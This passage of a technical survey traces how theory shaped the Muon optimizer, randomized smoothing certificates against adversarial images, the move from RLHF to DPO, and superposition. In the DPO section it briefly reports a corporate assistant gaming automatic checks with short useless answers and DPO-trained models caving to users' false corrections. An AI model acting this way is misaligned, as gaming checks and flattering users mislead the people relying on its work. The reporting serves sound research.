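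*The Newton-Muon Optimizer* offers yet another explanation, in which Muon is almost a form of Newton's method under a simplified model of each layer. In this account, Muon lacks only information about the layer's inputs, which Newton-Muon adds. Bernstein and Newhouse had stressed that their account, unlike Newton's method, needs no curvature, so people have now derived nearly the same update from two different starting points.

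### Productive and probably wrong

Bernstein and Newhouse proved that Shampoo without its memory of past gradients is steepest descent under the spectral norm, and no experiment can refute that. The claim that Muon trains networks well because the spectral norm suits them is separate. They offered it only as a hope, and most of the evidence is now against it, at least in its exact form.

Jordan needed only the algebra, which showed that a single, easily computed matrix, $UV^\top$, could replace Shampoo's two running totals and their inverse roots. Gradient boosting began in a similar way, with an exact restatement of AdaBoost that showed people which part to change. In Shampoo, that was the part that required the most computation. If Frans and colleagues are right, the theory also led Jordan to discard averaging that was part of what made Shampoo good. Muon succeeded anyway because it needed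 so much less computation, and others have since put some of the averaging back.

People could have reached Muon without the theory, since Orthogonal-SGDM was only a few changes away. But nobody made those changes for two years, and there was little reason to try because the idea had lost to a tuned baseline. Bernstein and Newhouse provided both a reason and the method of computation, and a working optimizer appeared within weeks.

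An explanation can therefore lead to a new method even if it is wrong about the cause. An explanation that fits the evidence better may also fail to produce a working method. Shumaylov and colleagues' account fits more of the experiments than the spectral-norm explanation does, but when they used it to adjust the exponent during training, the best value changed too erratically from batch to batch for the method to work.

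## Randomized smoothing: from a heuristic defence to a proof of robustness

Experiments can settle most of what matters about an optimizer such as Muon, since anyone can measure how fast it trains a model. Randomized smoothing is meant to ensure that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer. Testing cannot establish this safety property, because nobody can try every possible change. The method started as a heuristic, and a proof of robustness came later.

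### Adversarial examples

An image classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool. Someone who chooses the change carefully can usually alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives a different answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They often measure the change to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by its ordinary length. A change of length 1 could move a single value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by 8 steps out of 255. Modern classifiers often get almost nothing right under changes of length 0.5, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*

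Researchers have proposed many defences, usually on the evidence that known attacks failed against them. Many stopped working once somebody built a better attack. Nicholas Carlini, who broke several of them, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on this one problem.

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated range can change a given prediction. Most early methods for producing certificates had to analyse the inside of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that none of these methods scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet.

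### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It takes any classifier $f$, adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the base classifier, $g$ is the smoothed classifier, and the hyperparameter $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so one can think of it as drowning that change out. Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed defences of this kind but proved no guarantee.

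Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, supplied the first proof. Differential privacy is a theory of how to publish results from a database without revealing any one person's record. It asks for a randomized computation $A$ whose results have nearly the same distribution on two databases $d$ and $d'$ that differ slightly. For every set $S$ of possible results,

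$$P(A(d)\in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(d')\in S) + \gamma,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are small. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A small change to the image can then lower the top class's average score by only a limited amount, and raise any other class's score by only a limited amount. The top class must therefore stay on top if

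$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)] \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\gamma,$$

where $A_k$ is the score of the top class $k$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a negligible $\gamma$, its score has to be at least 2.7 times the runner-up's. Their method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet.

### The best possible radius

This bound was valid but loose, since the smoothed classifier was always more robust than it implied. Li and colleagues soon improved it using information theory, and Cohen and colleagues then found the best bound possible. Suppose the base classifier gives the top class with probability at least $p_A$ under noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then the smoothed classifier's answer is the same for every change shorter than

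$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times 2.56$, or 0.64. The bound from differential privacy gives only about 0.2 for the same numbers. Both calculations use the same classifier, so the whole gain comes from a better proof.

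The argument is short when there are only two classes, A and B. For a fixed change $\delta$, the noisy copies of $x$ and of $x+\delta$ form two overlapping clouds. We know only that the base classifier outputs A on at least a share $p_A$ of the first cloud, and we need it to output A on more than half of the second. The worst case is therefore a classifier that outputs A on exactly that share of the first cloud and on as little of the second as possible.

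Such a classifier should answer A at the points that are most likely in the first cloud relative to the second. (This is the idea of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.) With Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The change moves the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by the length of $\delta$, so the share of A falls to

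$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share from 90 per cent to as little as 75 per cent, and a change of length 0.64 can lower it to as little as 50 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone are not enough to certify a larger radius. For any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same probabilities gives a different vote after the change. The one with the flat boundary is an example.

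### Results on ImageNet

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. They also trained the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images tends to do badly on noisy ones.

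Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that got 67 per cent of unaltered images right, and 37 per cent at a radius of 1, with one that got 57 per cent right. PixelDP had certified 16 per cent at a radius of 0.5. It used a different network, so not all of the improvement comes from the theorem. But when Cohen and colleagues applied all three bounds to one ImageNet classifier, their own bound certified the most images.

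They also compared smoothing with the strongest earlier method on CIFAR-10, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and it did even better with a larger network that the earlier method could not have handled.

### Better base classifiers

The theorem turns robustness into the more familiar problem of recognizing noisy images. For a given amount of noise, the certified radius depends only on how reliably the base classifier does this, so a more reliable classifier gives larger certificates. Cohen and colleagues suggested training the base classifier to maximize certified accuracy directly, and MACER (2020) trains it for larger certified radii. SmoothAdv (2019) trains it on adversarial examples.

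Another approach is to remove the noise before classifying the image. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues placed a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues later used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, the kind the theorem requires. The only adjustment was to find the step $t$ of the diffusion process at which the noise matches $\sigma$. This means solving $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original image's variance that remains at step $t$.

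The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets, as Carlini and colleagues collected the figures.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16% (33%) | | |
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% (67%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 27% (40%) | 20% (40%) |
| MACER | 57% (68%) | 25% (48%) | 14% (48%) |
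| Custom denoiser | 33% (60%) | | |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% (82.8%) | 29.5% (60%) | 13.1% (60%) |

Some of the gain at small radii comes from a large classifier trained on extra data. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion denoiser with an ordinary classifier and no extra data certified 55.7 per cent at a radius of 0.5. This beat the custom denoiser's 41 per cent but fell slightly short of SmoothAdv's 57.6. Carlini and colleagues also found that denoisers work better when trained on many noise levels, even if they are used at only one, which nothing in the theorem predicts.

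*DensePure* (2022) tried to explain why diffusion models help and derived a method from the explanation. If clean images like the original are common, the denoising process is likely to return the original, so DensePure denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote. This is very slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that DensePure took up to 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image. Their method trains a single network to treat an image and its noisier versions alike, so it needs no separate denoiser. Its certified accuracy exceeded that of Carlini and colleagues' method by 5.3 per cent on average and by up to 11.6 per cent at larger radii, with about 85 times less computation.

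The main alternative to smoothing is a network that is 1-Lipschitz, as the critic in a Wasserstein GAN is supposed to be. The gap between its top two scores gives a certificate without sampling or any chance of error. The largest model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion weights and certifies 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with 41 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. Four years earlier, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser had reached 54.3 and 77.1 per cent on the same measures, though with extra data. Smoothing therefore still gives much better results for people who can accept a small chance of error and a lot of computation.

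### The costs of noise and sampling

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds and 100,000 noisy copies. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12 per cent of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, and reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it obscures the image. With the diffusion denoiser, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8 to 60 per cent as $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 1.

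Recent work tries to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network near each image by a linear function and uses that function to calculate the effect of noise. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the radius in one pass. Both methods put the guarantee at some risk, because an approximate radius is guaranteed only if one can also bound its error.

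Randomized smoothing is also difficult to apply to language models because text consists of discrete tokens, and adding Gaussian noise to a word has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. The theory itself is not limited to Gaussian noise, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended it to mislabelled training data. For text, one can hide random words instead, but *CluCERT* (2025) describes such uses as limited and says certification takes a lot of computation because it has to run the language model so many times. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both images and text, but only against changes to the image.

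Carlini sees a more basic problem, which is that a proof needs a formal definition of the behaviour it guarantees. With images, everyone agrees that the classifier should keep giving the original label, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer contains dangerous instructions.

### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers changes up to a certain length, but length can be a poor measure of what people care about. A standard-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. Brightening each by one step out of 255 is invisible, but the change has length 1.5, which is beyond most of the certificates in the table.

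The same arithmetic makes Gaussian smoothing weak when a change is measured by its largest entry, the norm that corresponds to Adam. By that measure, a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only for changes of up to a third of a step per value. Higher resolution does not help. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the radius, but a uniform change to every value also becomes twice as long, so the permitted change per value stays the same.

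Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can also change many pixel values, so these certificates are unlikely to cover such changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a certificate does not show that the answer is right. A classifier that gave the same answer to every image with probability 0.75 would get a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get one. This matters less in research papers, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but a user who doesn't know the right answer cannot check this. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may therefore give users a false sense of security, and that the research does not yet support practical use.

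### What the proof added

People had already found the voting method by experiment, and experiments could have shown that it resisted every attack anyone had tried. Many defences that later failed had the same kind of evidence. The proof, unlike any amount of testing, also covers attacks that nobody has invented, as long as the change to the input is small enough.

The theorem also gave researchers a quantity to improve. A higher $p_A$ always means a larger certified radius at the same noise level, whereas larger margins in boosting did not reliably reduce mistakes. Researchers can estimate $p_A$ for each image by counting votes. Because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, Carlini and colleagues could use a diffusion model built to generate images without a new proof.

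## From learning from human feedback to direct preference optimization

Carlini doubted that certificates would carry over to language models because nobody can define a dangerous answer mathematically. But people can often recognize one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on their judgments. It worked before anyone had a good explanation of its main safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A later explanation of that penalty led to direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires less compute.

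### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, and the program's rule for choosing what to do is its policy. A language model is a policy $\pi(y|x)$ for choosing answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 in three steps.

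1. Labellers look at several answers to the same prompt and pick the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed them four at a time, but most later work uses two.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.
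3. The policy trains to get high scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples answers from the policy, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely.

The third step does not maximize the score alone. It maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

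where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. If the starting model gives two answers 50 per cent each and the trained model gives them 90 and 10, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or 0.37.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues and gave practical reasons for it: it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. Their labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerful writing and 86 per cent for vivid description.

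### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, thought that few people understood why the penalty was there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest score. This would be a poor language model even if the scores were perfect, because it would never write anything else. With the penalty, the best policy is

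$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This has the form of Bayes's rule. The starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a good answer starts with probability 0.2 and a bad one with 0.8, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The good answer's probability is multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and after rescaling the good answer has probability 0.65 and the bad one 0.35.

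The proof takes one line of algebra, which turns the quantity to maximize into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this result to imitate reinforcement learning on models whose weights are inaccessible, and notes that the result was already known from control theory that treats choosing actions as inference. Ziegler and colleagues also wrote down the formula in 2019 to estimate the highest reward their policy could reach.

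Korbak and colleagues mostly added an interpretation. They argued that the technique succeeds because it moves the model towards a sensible target distribution, and that maximizing reward is incidental. Their evidence was that maximizing reward without the penalty ruins a model, while a related method that approaches a target distribution without reinforcement learning works about as well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work of alignment theory that builds on this view, adds that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account gave little help with choosing hyperparameters, and so far it had only described what people were already doing.

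### Solving for the reward

A year later Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a new method from the same formula, for which they credit earlier work. The formula gives the best policy for a known reward, and they solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

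Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues' summaries had up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than $10^{352}$ of them. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Write $y_w$ for the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Then

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)},$$

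and the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. Everything that remains is a probability that a language model can compute. One can therefore replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

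averaged over all the pairs. This is the whole method. It needs no reward model, and it doesn't sample any answers during training.

If $\beta=0.1$ and a pair has log-ratios of +2 and −1, the preferred answer is 7.4 times as likely as it was in the starting model, and the other answer is 0.37 times as likely. The log-ratios differ by 3, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times 3) = -\log 0.574 = 0.554$, compared with 0.693 before training, when both log-ratios are zero. One term of the gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up, and another pushes that of the other answer down. For this pair, both terms have a weight of $\beta\sigma(-0.3) = 0.1 \times 0.426 \approx 0.043$. Both also act on the same network parameters, so the preferred answer does not always become more likely. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left this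 weight out, the model could degenerate.

They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because any reward function can be written as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The derivation supplied the entire loss, whereas LogitBoost and the normalizer-free networks needed extra parts that people had found by trial and error.

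### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, a task with a known reward, using preferences supplied by a classifier. Over 22 training runs with various settings, DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO could use the true reward. Both methods maximize the same quantity in theory, so this result suggests that PPO failed to find the maximum.

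On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above a human-written summary 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36 per cent of the time and PPO's 26 per cent.

The dialogue experiment had a weaker baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to do better than Pythia-2.8B, a language model without preference training. They therefore compared DPO with picking the best of 128 sampled answers, which DPO matched or beat. All their models had at most 6 billion weights. They had hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$, which makes the results more impressive, but PPO has many more settings and is therefore easier to tune badly.

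### Where the equivalence fails

DPO and reinforcement learning have the same solution only under ideal conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered the case where every labeller prefers the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model can match a preference of 100 per cent only if the reward difference is infinite. The best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, and the penalty cannot prevent this, however large $\beta$ is.

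This is common in real data because most pairs have few labels. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning is less affected because a reward model never fits the comparisons perfectly, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

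Their alternative, called IPO, gives training a finite target. If $h$ is the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss for a pair is, up to a constant,

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so training would widen the gap of 3 in the worked pair to 5 and then stop. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.474 at 5 to 0.007 at 50. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on tiny artificial problems.

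Minimizing the DPO loss can also produce a policy that favors answers missing from the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The starting model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.1, B 0 and C 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on A and B. Reinforcement learning could not produce this policy, because the KL penalty for producing C would be infinite. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes the difference to sampling, since the penalty is an average over the current model's own answers and DPO never samples them.

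The proof that DPO loses nothing also assumes that the policy can represent every distribution over answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that this is true if each answer to each prompt has its own parameter. A real network has far fewer parameters, so it can express only some reward functions.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss, 0.554, as +2 and −1, although the first pair makes the preferred answer 0.37 times as likely as before. Several groups noticed that preferred answers do become less likely in practice, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) investigated where the lost probability goes.

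Researchers trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. A model stores a vector for each word and chooses the next word by comparing these vectors with its internal state. Training on this pair pushes the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

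The effect can be dangerous. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. From their analysis, they derived a score that measures how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers in a pair. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding ordinary training on the preferred answers. The explanation thus led to a new method, though a modest one that changes the training data and not the algorithm.

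Other researchers changed the algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) compares DPO with successors such as SimPO and ORPO, whose losses omit the starting model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers that the policies agree on. Their guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the data than DPO's, but it also assumes a separate number for every answer, as DPO's does.

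### Against well-tuned reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had done poorly in academic comparisons because people ran it badly. Their language model solved 38.6 per cent of introductory programming problems before reinforcement learning and only 18.0 per cent after standard PPO. They raised this to 44.4 per cent by rescaling the reward signal, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model for the KL penalty slowly follow the model in training.

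With these changes, PPO beat DPO in nearly every test. The table also includes iterated DPO, which repeatedly samples new answers from the current model, labels them, and trains on the new pairs.

| Measure | Before | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers (Llama 2, 7 billion weights) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score on the same questions | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
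| Competition programming problems solved (Code Llama, 34 billion weights) | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In ordinary dialogue the gap was smaller. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The programming result is less relevant to human preferences, because test cases decided whether a program was correct and PPO could use them directly as its reward. DPO still did much better in dialogue than RRHF and PRO, two other methods that skip the reward model, which both scored slightly below the model they started from. People were clearly looking for such methods without DPO's derivation, but they had not found one that worked as well.

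PPO's advantage takes a lot of computation. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that one PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. PPO scored slightly lower, although the team had not tuned it and thought that more effort might put it ahead. A group with a fixed budget could therefore easily do better with DPO, even if PPO is the better method.

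*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) asks why training a reward model first should help at all, when DPO fits the same comparisons without one. It probably helps partly because PPO trains on the model's own answers. Iterated DPO does too, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments it closed the safety gap but did not improve helpfulness.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Companies say little about how they train their leading models, so most of the evidence comes from reports on open or smaller ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model trained with DPO on pairs that contrast a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. The aim is to improve reasoning more than to match human values, a purpose DPO's inventors did not emphasize. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more conventional training on over 100,000 pairs, with $\beta=0.1$, to improve writing, instruction following and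 safety.

Other developers have put the reward model back, keeping DPO's loss but giving up much of its simplicity. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of models from the French company Mistral, and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) both describe online DPO, in which the current model produces pairs of answers and a reward model ranks the answers in each pair. The Phoenix version also uses the reward model's confidence, so a pair has little effect on training if the reward model gives only a 55 per cent probability that one answer is better. This avoids the false certainty that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticized.

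Some developers have dropped DPO and gone back to reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses it so that the reward acts on the model's own answers. When a program can check the answer, many developers now use that check as the reward, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites avoiding a noisy reward model as the reason. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO made a corporate assistant's answers about 1.5 times longer but did not improve how well it followed instructions. When the team switched to automatic checks, the model learned to pass them with short, useless answers, an example of the reward-seeking that worries alignment researchers.

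### Cheaper training on the same judgments

DPO made preference training available to groups that could not have managed PPO, and some of them use it for safety. The developers of Index SLM used DPO to train their model to refuse unsafe requests. Refusals written by people made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, so they used refusals the model had written itself. But nothing in DPO's derivation makes the trained model safer than one trained with reinforcement learning. At best, DPO reaches the same policy for less money, and Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that it can do much worse.

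DPO doesn't correct the judgments either. It fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same comparisons, so it inherits their flaws. Ziegler and colleagues found an early example of such flaws when they trained GPT-2 to summarize. The model mostly copied whole sentences, in 98 per cent of cases for news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers apparently judged accuracy by looking for copied text because that was quick, so a better optimizer would only have learned to copy faster.

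Labellers also disagree. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of labellers agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Many of these workers lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and their preferences may not represent anyone else's. A single reward function, whether explicit or implicit in a policy, can express this disagreement only as noise.

Using models as judges brings other problems. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO made the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers to factual questions when told they were wrong. It gave in 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. The training data contained no examples of this behaviour, but in half of the pairs the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one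 from a small model, and the large model gave in 22.5 times as often. Six other preference losses, including IPO, had the same effect, while ordinary training on the preferred answers had less than half the effect.

DPO's formula helps explain why. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rest, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Training on this reward therefore amplifies any tendency in which the two models differ, including those nobody looked for. Blank and colleagues predicted that the trained model would give in more often when the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates of giving in was larger. Across 15 pairs of teachers, this log ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation. When they swapped the labels on the Olmo pairs, the trained model's rate fell to 0.6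 per cent.

Filtering out suspicious examples hardly helped because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. But a developer can measure both teachers before generating any data and choose a pair that does not differ in this way.

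## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The habit of giving in that Blank and colleagues studied came from training data, but nobody could have spotted it by reading that data. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find such habits inside the trained network by working out what its parts compute. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, came from a hypothesis about why those parts are hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders have helped people find things they weren't looking for, but when people know what they want to detect, a much simpler method usually works better.

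### Neurons with several jobs

The simplest way to interpret a neural network would be to examine one unit, or neuron, at a time. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some neurons clearly detected curves, but one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seemed to be polysemantic.

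Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested a possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and its direction is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. When several features are present, the layer's activations are the sum

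$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. In $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but when $m$ is large there is room for far more that are nearly so. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, they seldom interfere, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses.

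Most of this was already familiar. Researchers had long known that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that properties such as gender are directions. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to natural images. Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used it to separate the different meanings of a word within its vector. Elhage and colleagues added a network in which they could watch superposition happen.

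### Five features in two dimensions

They made artificial data so that they would know the true features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training minimizes the squared error of each feature times a weight for that feature's importance. The columns of $W$ are the features' directions.

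With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a network without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements.

Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between neighbours is 0.31 and the overlap between any other two is −0.81. A bias of −0.31 cancels the overlap between neighbours, and the ReLU sets anything negative to zero.

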